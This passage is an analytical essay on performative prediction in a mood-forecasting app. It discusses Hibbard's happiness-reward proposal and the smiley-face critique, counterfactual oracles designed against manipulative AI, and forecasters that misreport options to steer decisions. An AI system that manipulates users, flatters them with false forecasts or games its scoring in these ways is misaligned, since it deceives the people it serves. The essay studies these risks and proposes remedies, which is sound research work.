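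Anyone who knew p\* could find the best forecast for any objective by going through the possible values of ŷ for each person and picking the one with the lowest expected loss. But p\* may be far too complicated to learn, so Kim and Perdomo ask for something weaker, a performative omnipredictor. A developer can use this model, p̃(x, ŷ), in the same way. For every objective on a list, the forecasts it recommends do nearly as well as the best rule in a chosen set. The list may include squared error, 1 − y, mixtures of the two, and even objectives that contradict each other.

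An example from the paper, translated here into moods, shows why an ordinary regression isn't enough. Half of users are cheered by an upbeat forecast and let down by a gloomy one, and the other half react the opposite way. If the reactions are strong enough, the chance of a good day is 70% after the forecast that suits the user and 30% after the other. The developer assigns forecasts at random and fits a logistic regression in which the type of user and the type of forecast each have a separate effect. Good days follow half of the upbeat forecasts and half of the gloomy ones, and each type of user has good days half the time. The regression therefore predicts a 50% chance of a good day for everybody, although choosing the right forecast for each user would raise it to 70%. Adding the product of the two variables would solve the problem here, but with hundreds of variables nobody knows in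 advance which products to add.

Kim and Perdomo's algorithm starts from a rough model and audits it. The audit looks for an objective and a rule for which the model's estimate of the average loss is wrong by more than a tolerance ε. The algorithm corrects the model there and repeats, for a number of rounds of the order of 1/ε². It checks the rules in the comparison set and also the rules that the model itself recommends. Once all the estimates are within ε, the guarantee follows in three steps:

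- The recommended rule really does about as well as the model estimates.
- According to the model, no rival does better, because that is how the developer picked the recommendation.
- Each rival really does about as well as the model estimates, so none can beat the recommendation by more than 2ε.

The training data must again come from a trial that assigns forecasts at random. But the same trial can be used for many objectives, because the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives. A user could ask for accuracy on weekdays and encouragement at weekends, and the developer wouldn't have to collect new data.

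This makes it easier to postpone the choice between accuracy and happiness, but doesn't settle who should make that choice. Two of the objectives in Kim and Perdomo's example require steering people towards opposite outcomes, and the omnipredictor works equally well for both. An advertiser who sold more to unhappy people could use it to work out how to make people unhappy.

### When yesterday's forecast changes today's mood

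Outcome performativity fits graduation better than mood. Like Perdomo's calibration theorem, it no longer applies if last night's forecast has changed today's rating. Kim and Perdomo extend their guarantee to changes in the mix of people, such as an influx of older users, if the developer specifies the possible changes in advance, but they exclude changes that the forecasts cause.

Suppose that half of any departure from the woman's usual 6 carries over to the next day, and that b = 0.5. The app shows her a 10 on Tuesday evening and no forecasts after that. Her mood is 8 on Wednesday, 7 on Thursday, 6.5 on Friday and so on. The gains over her usual mood add up to four points, but a developer who looked only at Wednesday would count two.

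The one-day method can also overrate a forecast. Suppose the woman minds that Wednesday fell short of the 10, and each point of shortfall lowers her happiness on Thursday by a point. She goes from 8 on Wednesday to 5 on Thursday, then 5.5, then 5.75. Her losses from Thursday onwards add up to two points, which cancels Wednesday's gain, but the one-day method would still recommend the forecast.

Both the carry-over and the disappointment are invented here. Similar moods on consecutive days don't prove that one day's mood carries over to the next. Someone with a miserable job may be low on both Wednesday and Thursday because of the job, in which case cheering her up on Wednesday wouldn't improve her mood on Thursday.

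To get round the problem, the developer could randomise whole months of forecasts instead of single evenings and take the month's average mood as the outcome. That gives her one data point per user per month. She could also model the sequence of days explicitly. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe basic performative prediction as a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choices in reinforcement learning, but without memory. Adding memory lets today's state depend on yesterday's forecast, but the developer then has far more to estimate. With eleven possible forecasts each evening, there are about 380 trillion possible sequences over fourteen evenings, so she would have to assume that a few numbers, such as yesterday's rating, capture all the effects of earlier forecasts.

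### What happens when users notice

Trust also carries over. The developer measured a slope of 0.5 among people who had no reason to doubt the app. If the app forecasts a 10 every evening and they keep having 8s, they will learn to discount its forecasts. If the slope falls to 0.1, a forecast of 10 produces a mood of 6.4, so the gain shrinks from 2 points to 0.4 and the error grows from 2 points to 3.6.

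Under the loss −y, a gain of 0.4 is still better than none, so the developer would keep flattering users who hardly believe the forecasts. Any objection to this has to rest on things the loss leaves out. A user can't plan her week around a forecast that is always 10, and she is likely to ignore the app on an evening when a true warning would have made her ring a friend. Including later days in the objective would capture some of this, but only if the developer knows how quickly trust falls and whether it recovers. I treat the slope of 0.1 as a guess, since real users might discount flattery faster, or hardly at all.

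### Steering by words and steering by help

The problem with flattery comes from using the forecast itself to make people happier. For the woman whose friend rings only when the forecast is below 5, the app has to show something like 4.9 to get her to the 7 that his call brings, so its forecast is wrong by about two points. But if the app can ask him to ring, it can correctly forecast a 7, and she is just as happy without being misled.

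Kim and Perdomo use the same symbol, ŷ, for a prediction and for a decision such as sending a tutor. Their mathematics works for either, but the two are ethically very different. Choosing help for the happiness it produces is ordinary good practice in medicine and teaching, and it doesn't pressure anyone to say false things. Much of the second view's appeal comes from such cases, including the schools, but they don't support choosing a forecast for the happiness it produces. A trial that gives people a forecast together with advice measures only the combined effect of the two.

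When there isn't enough help for everybody, who receives it depends on the loss. A therapist with time for one call could raise one patient's mood from 3 to 3.5 or another's from 5 to 7. Under the loss −y, the call goes to the second patient, who is already better off, because she gains more. If each point below 5 counted five times as much as a point above it, the call would go to the first patient, by 2.5 to 2. Many clinicians would prefer that, but the choice of weights is a judgement about fairness and can't be derived from the patients' average mood.

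### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, took the idea of acting on predicted happiness much further. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed it as a way to ensure that machines far more intelligent than people would be safe. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more powerful machines, which would be rewarded for human happiness and punished for unhappiness. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness and would use the predictions as values. Hibbard warned against reducing those values to the average, since the deaths of unhappy people would raise it. He wanted the machines to act like a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed.

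In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used this proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter. He asked whether the machine might classify a tiny picture of a smiley face with smiling humans, and end up tiling the galaxy with molecular smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called these assumptions contradictory, because they required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. In a June 2006 mailing-list message, he also asked Yudkowsky to address his newer design, which replaced fixed recognition with a machine that keeps relearning what human happiness looks like and has its learning reinforced by people's agreement.

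Yudkowsky (2006), in a message the next day, answered that the problem affects supervised learning in general. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody can mark one as a mistake. By the time it can make them, human frowns count for little against the vast number of smileys. In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, he separated two abilities that Hibbard's reply had treated as one. Any competent machine can distinguish a smiley from a smile. Whether it classifies both as "happy" depends on how it generalises from its training examples, which are consistent with either answer.

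Hibbard's best response was that people face the same difficulty and cope with it by learning from one another what a word covers. Hibbard argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn what they agree on, and they agree very clearly that a smiley is not a human. That seems a reasonable answer about recognition, as long as people can judge the strange cases before the machine acts on them.

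It doesn't answer the other argument in *Magical Categories*, which applies even if the machine classifies every facial expression exactly as Hibbard would. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could force their faces into a smile. Recognizing a sign of happiness perfectly doesn't help if the sign can be produced without the happiness. A mood app has a mild form of this problem, since its developer sees only the numbers that users type.

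In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard himself identified a fault in his design, which was that the machine would change people so that they were easier to satisfy. He declared the dispute about smileys moot, but the fault he conceded is close to the forced smile, because in both cases the machine gets its reward by altering the people it was supposed to make happy.

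## Third view: the forecast should say what would happen without it

Hibbard's machine had an incentive to alter people because its reward depended on how they turned out. Supporters of the third view want to remove that incentive by having the app forecast how the woman would feel if it told nobody anything. The app then couldn't make its forecast more accurate by influencing her.

In the running example that forecast is 6, whatever her slope. But a forecast that comes true once people have read it may not exist, as with the woman whose friend rings when the forecast is below 5, or there may be several. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* gives the example of a newspaper that forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. There is a single chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing, but readers react to a printed forecast, and with the response curve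 in the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all turn out right. Retraining can lead to different ones depending on the newspaper's first guess.

This kind of forecast also suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a system rewarded for answers that come true may word those answers to be self-fulfilling. But people who ask about future risks usually want a prediction that helps them prevent the harm it predicts.

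### One person, three right answers

Statisticians can write the target as

E[Y | X, do(no forecast)]

Y is the outcome, here 1 if the woman has a low week and 0 if she doesn't. E is the average, here the probability of a low week. The vertical bar means "given", and X is what the app knows about her. The do(…) notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets a condition from outside rather than just observing it. For example, users who saw no forecast last week may have switched off their notifications because they already felt low, so their average would overstate the risk for a typical user whose app stays silent.

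Suppose the woman's risk of a low week depends on the forecast as follows.

| What happens | Risk of a low week |
|---|---|
| The app says nothing | 40% |
| She reads a forecast of 40% and gets no help | 45% |
| She reads it and her therapist adds a session | 20% |

All three figures are correct, but they are answers to different questions. Suppose her therapist has one free hour, and another patient has a 25% risk whatever anybody does. If the app forecasts what will happen after everyone has reacted, and expects the woman to get help, it will show 20% for her and 25% for the other patient. The therapist will then give the hour to the other patient, who gains nothing from it, and the woman's risk will be 40% or more. If the app had shown the risks without the forecast, 40% and 25%, he would have correctly given the hour to the woman.

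"No forecast" needs a definition, because it could mean either that the app gives her no forecast this week, after months of forecasts that have already affected her, or that she never installed the app. Each definition gives one right answer, but the two answers may differ.

### The same choice in medicine

Doctors often offer treatment to patients whose predicted risk is high. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) points out that this practice assumes the prediction is the risk without treatment. Often it isn't, because some patients in the data used to build the model began treatment after the moment of prediction. Suppose that in the app's records, everyone like the woman read the forecast, and half of them then got help. An ordinary model would average the two groups' risks, 20% and 45%, and predict 32.5%, which isn't her risk under any plan.

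The remedy is to make the treatment plan part of what the model predicts. Sperrin and colleagues describe how to do this by correcting the model with treatment effects from clinical trials. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) estimates risk under several preventive treatments, using the records of 4 million people in the UK. It models how each treatment changes risk factors that also serve as predictors. A simpler model had given inconsistent risks for blood-pressure treatment over time, and the new method corrected this without getting worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. But the method assumes that the causal links between treatments, risk factors and outcomes are known, which is reasonable for blood-pressure drugs but much harder to justify for mood.

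Knowing each patient's risk without treatment isn't enough to decide who should be treated. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes choosing people by their baseline risk from choosing them by how much they would benefit. If an extra session would cut one patient's risk from 60% to 58% and the woman's from 40% to 20%, the woman should have it, even though her risk without it is lower. To work this out, the therapist needs two forecasts for each patient, one with the session and one without.

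### Why rewarding accuracy doesn't produce it

A developer might hope to get the 40% just by rewarding accuracy. A scoring rule awards points based on the forecast and the outcome. It is "strictly proper" if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best average score only by reporting its true belief. Squared error is strictly proper.

Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy no longer guarantees honesty when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose that, without help, each ten-point increase in the forecast adds 2.5 points to the woman's risk, and that a forecast of 40% leaves her at 45%. A forecast of 46.7% would match her risk after she read it. But a forecast of 45% has the smallest expected squared error, even though it leaves her risk at 46.25%. A forecaster rewarded for minimizing that error would therefore report 45%, which is neither her risk without a forecast nor her risk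 after reading one.

The main theorem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* shows that this is the normal case. If the scoring rule is smooth and strictly proper, and the curve linking forecast to outcome is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability that the best-scoring forecast also comes true is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The penalty for a misstatement grows with the square of the error, so it is tiny when the misstatement is very small. But the misstatement also shifts the outcome, which usually changes how predictable the outcome is, and that effect on the score grows in direct proportion to the error. A small enough misstatement in the right direction therefore improves the score overall, as in the coin-flip example.

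The paper also limits how large the error can be:

distance between forecast and resulting probabilities ≤ L_f × L_G / γ

L_f is the most the outcome can move when the forecast moves by one unit. L_G limits how fast an honest forecaster's expected score changes as the outcome becomes more or less predictable, and γ measures how sharply the rule penalises misstatements. For squared error and two outcomes, the error is at most the slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. The woman's forecast is 5 points from 50%, so the limit is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 points, which equals the error above. With the same slope, a forecast near 0% or 100% could be wrong by up to 12.5 points.

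Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. With two outcomes, the developer can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like, but such rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might have to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two in three and a few cents near one in two. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and an app that forecasts low, middling and good weeks already has three. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10 on average.

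These results concern a forecaster that takes its own influence into account, which ordinary retraining doesn't do. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists ways a model could come to steer people anyway. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or competition might favour models that happen to steer. A company that tried twenty versions of a mood app and kept the one with the smallest error could end up with such a model without intending to.

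### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design that removes the incentive. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that can only answer questions. They assumed the worst about it, namely that it is arbitrarily intelligent and would manipulate its users if that paid. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

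1. The system writes down its forecast.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide it. This "erasure" has a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the system gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the forecast.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic process waits for the outcome and rewards the system with a proper scoring rule.

The system can earn a reward only when nobody reads its forecast, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. It does best by forecasting the average outcome when the forecast is erased. Because erasures are random, this equals E[Y | X, do(no forecast)], which is 40% for the woman.

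The design assumes that the system cannot manipulate the automatic scoring. It also assumes that the outcome can be measured after an erasure, so the woman has to keep rating her mood in weeks when she hears no forecast. Finally, it assumes that nobody responds to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting what happens when people read the second one's answer.

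A mood app adds two difficulties. If the woman expects a forecast every Sunday, its absence may worry her, and her mood after an erasure will then differ from what it would have been without the app. The app also makes a forecast every week, so if its developer rewards it for the total across weeks, a forecast shown this week could raise its total reward by making her next few weeks easier to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this second problem by ending the episode after each answer.

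They tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 when the forecast stayed hidden. When the public saw it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. So if the network published a forecast of 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. This is the intended result, but an investor who relied on the published 6 would have been wrong, and the forecast would have had to be 10.5 to come true.

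### What the reader wants to know

The investor's complaint applies to the woman too. She wants to know how she will feel next week, but the app forecasts how she would have felt if she hadn't looked, so the 40% is no longer her risk once she has read it.

*Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* responds to a similar complaint, that clinical trial estimates for a scenario that didn't happen are often of limited value. It argues that such estimates can still be relevant. In diabetes trials, for example, some patients take rescue medication when their assigned drug isn't enough. European regulators accept an estimate of what the drug would have done without the rescue medication, because doctors want to know what the drug itself does.

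That reply works well for the therapist, who wants to know what will happen if he does nothing, but less well for the woman, who has already read the forecast and may be deciding whether to accept a dinner invitation.

A separate forecast for each possible action would serve both of them. The app could say that her risk is 45% if she does nothing and 20% if she has an extra session. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when such forecasts are well defined. Its example is a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing and so to few cases. No single forecast comes true, but "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government decides. Similarly, for the woman whose friend rings when the forecast is below 5, the app can forecast a mood of 7 if he rings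 and 4 if he doesn't, and it will be right without randomising.

The menu works in these cases because the forecast affects the outcome only through the action listed in the menu. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when only which variables can affect which is known, this condition is also necessary to guarantee that a correct menu exists. Mood forecasts often violate it, because reading a gloomy forecast can lower someone's mood directly. The 45% risk in the woman's menu came from reading a forecast of 40%, and a different forecast might have produced a different risk. A menu that only her therapist sees would come closer to meeting the condition, as long as his manner doesn't reveal what he read.

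### Forecasters that compete

Menus create a new incentive to mislead, because nobody observes the outcome of an option that nobody takes. Suppose the therapist can either ring the woman, which gives her a 50% chance of a good week, or send her to a group session, which gives her 25%. If the app reports both figures honestly, he rings, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If it falsely reports 20% for the call, he chooses the group session, and its expected error falls to about 0.19 because the outcome is easier to predict. This halves the woman's chance of a good week, and no recorded outcome can expose the false figure for the call. Hudson recounts a 2010 proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that no scoring rule fully solves this problem for a single forecaster if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best.

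Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters. Each submits a forecast for every option, and its score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The therapist chooses the option with the most favourable forecast from any forecaster.

Suppose both forecasters report 20% for the call. The therapist chooses the group session, and both score zero because they are equally accurate. If one forecaster switches to an honest 50%, the therapist rings instead. The honest forecaster's expected squared error is then 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so it gains 0.09 by being honest. Neither forecaster gains by steering the therapist towards an outcome that is easier to predict, because both would benefit equally and the subtraction cancels the benefit. Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can do better by changing its report, the therapist takes the option he would prefer if he knew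 the true chances, and the forecasts for that option are honest. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can guarantee this.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which no mood model does. Forecasters also have no positive reason to be accurate about options that the therapist is certain not to take, although he can give them one by sometimes choosing at random among the acceptable options. The menu also has to be detailed enough, because if "ring her" could mean five minutes or an hour, a forecast can still influence which he chooses.

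Hudson's experiments used an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained for ordinary accuracy became good at predicting the outcome of the action the simulated user chose but worse at predicting the outcomes of the others, and the user's benefit soon levelled off. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. But Hudson built the incentive to steer the user into the ordinary training by letting the models adjust for how their forecasts affected the user's choice. The experiments therefore test zero-sum scoring as a remedy, not how often models learn to steer on their own.

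Boeken and colleagues describe an alternative for a single forecaster, in which the therapist could reward it for good weeks and add a bonus for accuracy. The call improves the chance of a good week by 25 points, so if the bonus is worth less than that, the forecaster can't gain by sending the woman to the group session. But if the forecast also affects her mood directly, rewarding the forecaster for good weeks would encourage it to flatter her, which is the problem the third view was meant to avoid.

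### Outcomes that nobody can observe

None of these designs solves the problem that each person lives through only one version of the week. As more people use the app, fewer weeks unaffected by forecasts are left to learn from.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows that, without further assumptions, the average outcome under a given treatment can lie anywhere in a range as wide as the share of people who didn't get that treatment. Suppose 90% of users like the woman see forecasts, and 40% of the rest have a low week. The remaining 10% then contribute 4 percentage points to the group's risk of a low week without forecasts. Nobody knows what the other 90% would have contributed, so the group's risk could be anything from 4% to 94%. If all of them see forecasts, the risk could be anything from 0% to 100%.

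To narrow the range, analysts often assume that treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that this assumption fails if the decision also depended on something unrecorded, such as a professional's impression of the person. It would fail, for example, if a therapist called the patients who had sounded worst on the phone. The counterfactual oracle's random erasures make the assumption true by design, but they leave some people without a warning that could have helped them.

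In some medical cases, such randomising would be unthinkable. Shen (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), treatment decisions such as withdrawing life support had led to death, so nobody knows whether they would otherwise have recovered. Independent experts reviewed these cases and guessed what would have happened, and Shen trained a model on the guesses and the known outcomes. The model can therefore learn from these cases too, though nobody can check whether the guesses are right.

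A menu needs undisturbed data for every option. If a third of users follow each of three plans, the range for each plan's average risk is 67 percentage points wide without any assumptions. Some combinations of forecast and plan will also be very rare. If therapists do their job, hardly anybody with a high forecast goes without help, so the app will have the least data on high-risk patients who get no help.

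## Fourth view: machines should not act on forecasts of happiness

Holders of the fourth view think a machine shouldn't show people forecasts of their happiness, send those forecasts to others, or use them to decide what people see, whatever the forecasts aim at. Random erasures, menus and competing forecasters don't resolve this objection, because an app still tells somebody how the woman is going to feel.

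Few writers defend the strict form of this view. The main arguments for it come from people who accept some uses of the technology, and each argument rules out different uses.

### Working out what one feels

A mood app treats a feeling as a fact about the user that exists before anybody asks about it. Boehner, DePaula and colleagues (2007), in *How emotion is made and measured*, call this the informational model of emotion. Drawing on the historian Otniel Dror, they trace it to nineteenth-century laboratories, where physiologists turned emotions into numbers and graphs because they saw no other way to study them scientifically. The numbers and graphs left out whatever was personal or differed between cultures.

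On this view, people work out what they feel by expressing it and seeing how others react, and a vague sensation gradually takes on a meaning. Many of these meanings come from culture. On the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk, the anthropologist Catherine Lutz described an emotion called *song*, roughly "justifiable anger", which people feel when somebody takes more than a fair share of a communal meal. A visitor who didn't know the rules about sharing might feel irritated, but wouldn't feel *song*.

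Suppose the woman wakes up on Wednesday feeling heavy. She might be tired, hurt by something her friend said, or at the start of a bad spell, and normally she would find out by talking to someone or seeing how the morning went. If the app has told her to expect a low mood, she has an answer before she has asked herself what she feels. This matters even if the answer is right, because on Boehner and colleagues' account her feeling was not yet settled, and the forecast helped settle it.

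Stark and Hoey (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, add that researchers don't agree on what an emotion is. Some define it as a felt experience, others as a judgement about a situation or a drive to act. A developer has to choose a definition, and users then see the model's output as a measurement. People often adjust their attitudes to fit a measure that looks objective, so a model that describes emotions also prescribes them. Stark and Hoey call predictions of a particular person's emotional state "always suspect", because even the better models extrapolate from typical reactions. This objection is weaker against models fitted to one person's own ratings, like those in the Northeastern pilot, but those models still assume that the person will keep reacting as before.

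People may readily defer to a machine about their own feelings, even when it is designed to invite doubt. In a study by Howell, Devendorf and colleagues (2018), *Tensions of Data-Driven Reflection*, 17 people wore a shirt over two days whose pinstripes turned from grey to white when their skin conductance jumped. Pleasant and unpleasant excitement both raise skin conductance, and exercise or warm weather could also set off the stripes. Wearers could trigger or cancel the change themselves by squeezing a button. Howell and colleagues hoped all this would make people question the display, but wearers rarely questioned what the shirt had to do with their feelings, and some started to worry about how much feeling they had. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the stripes altered what people felt. Experiments with false emotional feedback test that effect.

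The argument is weaker for some of what a wellbeing app might forecast. Depression also disturbs sleep, and a person who has slept three hours a night for a week didn't cause that by how she interpreted her feelings. Boehner and colleagues accept that emotion has a bodily side, and they still see a use for machines. One of their examples is Affector, a video window between two coworkers' offices that distorts the picture by rules the coworkers set, for instance by adding ghost trails when somebody moves. It contains no model of emotion, and its designers judged it by whether it got the two to reflect on each other's feelings, not by whether they guessed them correctly. A mood app designed on the same principle might show the woman a month of her ratings next to what she did each day, and leave the forecasting to her.

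### Influence and manipulation

Better models might keep machines from misreading people, but Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that they would create a different problem, because a system that can recognise emotions and predict how people behave when they feel them can also manipulate people.

Farina separates manipulation from ordinary influence. Someone who knows that a friend wants to take up running may text her to suggest a run. He influences her, but she knows what he is doing and why. Iago lies to Othello until Othello, who doesn't know Iago's reasons, is jealous enough to kill his wife. Borrowing from the philosopher Michael Klenk, Farina says that manipulation occurs when an injustice gives people beliefs, desires or emotions they would not otherwise have had, and they have no access to the reasons behind the influence. The influencer may be hiding those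 reasons, or may not care enough to make them visible, so manipulation doesn't require intent. The definition therefore covers systems that learn to manipulate during training without anyone having planned it.

People use emotions to make decisions. On the strongest theory Farina considers, a moral judgement is a feeling, and reasoning only justifies it afterwards. On a milder theory, emotions make people more aware of their values. Either way, whoever can induce an emotion can change a decision without offering a reason. Farina imagines a recommender system that has learned which articles make one user angry, and that she stays online longer when she is angry. It shows her another such article, and she posts a furious comment, believing that she is responding to the news.

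Her test also rules out some cases of asking the woman's friend to ring, which seemed a harmless and honest alternative to flattery under the second view. If the woman set up the arrangement herself, she can see how the app is influencing her. But if she thinks he rang because she had been on his mind, she is being cheered up for reasons hidden from her, even though every number the app showed her was accurate and she had a better day.

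Farina objects to some such uses, but not all. She accepts an app that warns users about an emotion that has led them into dangerous behaviour before, if they would want the warning. She thinks reading emotions becomes a problem when users would not have agreed to it, don't know about it, or know that it happens but not what it is for.

Most current forecasts, like the stress alerts described earlier, are not good enough for this kind of fine control. But steering doesn't require good forecasts. As Stark and Hoey point out, a company can test two versions of a page and see which gets the bigger reaction while understanding very little about the people who reacted.

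Studies of emotion recognition offer some evidence on whether people would agree if asked. In *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 American social media users, many of whom found the technology invasive and scary and associated it with a loss of autonomy and control. They also cite a British survey by Andrew McStay in which 50.6% of people were uncomfortable with it and only 8.2% were comfortable with inferences linked to them personally. These attitudes concern platforms that read emotions for their own purposes, and someone who installs a mood app to get forecasts may feel quite differently.

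### The wish not to know

The woman may not want to hear a forecast even if it is correct, its purpose is disclosed and it puts no pressure on her. In medicine, a person whose parent had Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, can already decline the genetic test that would show whether she will develop it. The case for a similar right here is that knowledge of a likely relapse is itself a burden, and that the person who would bear it should decide whether to be told.

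In *Requirements and Concerns of Individuals Remitted From Depression for an Early Relapse*, Coenen, Maerevoet and colleagues (2025) held three focus groups in Ghent with 17 people who had recovered from depression. The groups discussed a planned app that would detect early signs of relapse using data from questionnaires, phones and smartwatches. For two days beforehand, the participants answered questions about their mood six times a day.

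A considerable number said they would prefer no feedback. Some feared that they would take a downward trend to heart and so cause the decline, and one explained that a message about worsening sleep could keep a person awake. Some suggested showing the results only to their therapist, but others worried about a therapist confronting them with the data. The questions alone had made many of them feel worse, and some said they would delete the app once they felt better because it reminded them of having been ill.

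The same groups also asked for weekly overviews, explanations of any predicted decline, and support when one came. Some thought the app might notice a relapse sooner than they would. The study therefore supports letting people choose what they see much more strongly than it supports a ban. The fears it recorded were also about an app that had not yet shown anyone a forecast, and one of the three groups had only two people.

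A Dutch experiment seems at first to count against this view. In *Patients’ and Psychologists’ Preferences for Feedback Reports on Expected Mental Health Treatment*, Hilhorst, van der Stappen and colleagues (2022) gave 68 patients and 36 psychologists 12 or 13 choices each between two reports. Every report said that symptoms were not expected to improve during treatment. Both groups cared most that the report named the specific factors behind the prediction. Specific advice came next, followed by a score or a probability instead of a flat "no improvement", and then by pictures alongside the text.

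Nobody in the experiment could decline a prediction, so it shows how to break bad news to people who have agreed to hear it, but not how many would agree. Its most popular feature is also the one that could do harm if the fears in Ghent are justified. One specific factor in the Dutch reports was that the patient's disturbed sleep could make the treatment less successful.

A right not to know is also harder to respect than it sounds. If the app offers a forecast only in weeks when the risk is high, or the therapist rings only after a bad forecast, the person can infer the forecast from the offer or the call. To prevent this, the app would have to make its offer on a fixed day whatever it had predicted, and the therapist would have to ring in some of the good weeks too.

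### Who answers for a forecast that comes true

Suppose the app forecasts a bad week, so the therapist postpones the difficult session that might have helped, and the woman then has a bad week. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) explains why there may be no good answer to the question of who is responsible. Neither the developer nor the therapist meant it to happen. The developer can reply that her job was only to predict the outcome, not to influence it, and the therapist can reply that he was only preparing for the week he had been told to expect.

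King and Mertens call the underlying error a process mistake, where people treat something as beyond the influence of their own activity when it is not. The mistake is easier to make when one team predicts and another acts, and King and Mertens find that businesses promote this separation as good practice. They recommend that the teams coordinate more closely and that somebody keep track of the whole system.

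Even then, a self-fulfilling forecast gets little scrutiny because, as with Merton's bank, the outcome seems to prove it right. King and Mertens call the mistakes behind such forecasts "errors without error signals".

If the woman, her therapist and the developer all know that the app forecasts an 8 only to produce an 8, then in King and Mertens' view the forecast becomes a step towards shaping the outcome and is no longer a prediction, and whoever takes that step can be asked to justify it. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025) extends the responsibility to deployers, regulators and policy-makers, and notes that the ethics of performative prediction has received little attention compared with bias and fairness.

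### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits two relevant practices. One is the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An app that forecast a 10 every evening to cheer the woman up would be deceptive, but the ban would probably not cover it, because a harmful decision would be hard to identify. The Act's recitals also exempt lawful psychological treatment, for example where the patient has explicitly consented.

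The other prohibition covers AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, even with their consent, except for medical or safety reasons. A European university that gave its students wristbands like those of Picard's group to monitor their moods would probably break this rule unless it had a medical purpose. However, the Act doesn't apply to systems built solely for research.

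Elsewhere, companies may infer emotions. If they do so from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pulse, the Act classes the system as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it. An app that forecasts mood from typed ratings falls outside the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. It may also fall outside the workplace ban, but this is less certain because the ban doesn't mention biometric data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. The ban also refers to inferring emotions, not forecasting them, so there is some doubt about whether it covers a prediction of next Wednesday's mood. The Act doesn't give people a right not to be shown a forecast.

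### What silence costs, and what consent settles

The obvious objection to the fourth view is that withholding a forecast also has consequences. In the third view's example, a forecast followed by an extra session halved the woman's risk of a low week. If a developer computes that forecast and withholds it, the woman may reasonably ask the developer to defend that choice.

Failing to warn someone about depression can do serious harm. Coenen and colleagues describe patients who seek help only once their symptoms are severe and then join a waiting list, so treatment begins in the middle of a full episode. Recovery becomes less likely if it doesn't start within the first few months, so a warning that got someone onto the list a month earlier could matter a great deal. How much weight this deserves depends on how many warnings are right and how many lead to treatment, and neither number is available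 for an app still at the prototype stage.

Consent addresses much of the objection to acting on forecasts. An app that shows forecasts only on request, on a fixed day, largely respects the wish not to know. If it also states what it uses the forecasts for and whom it will contact, it removes the concealment that Farina's charge of manipulation depends on.

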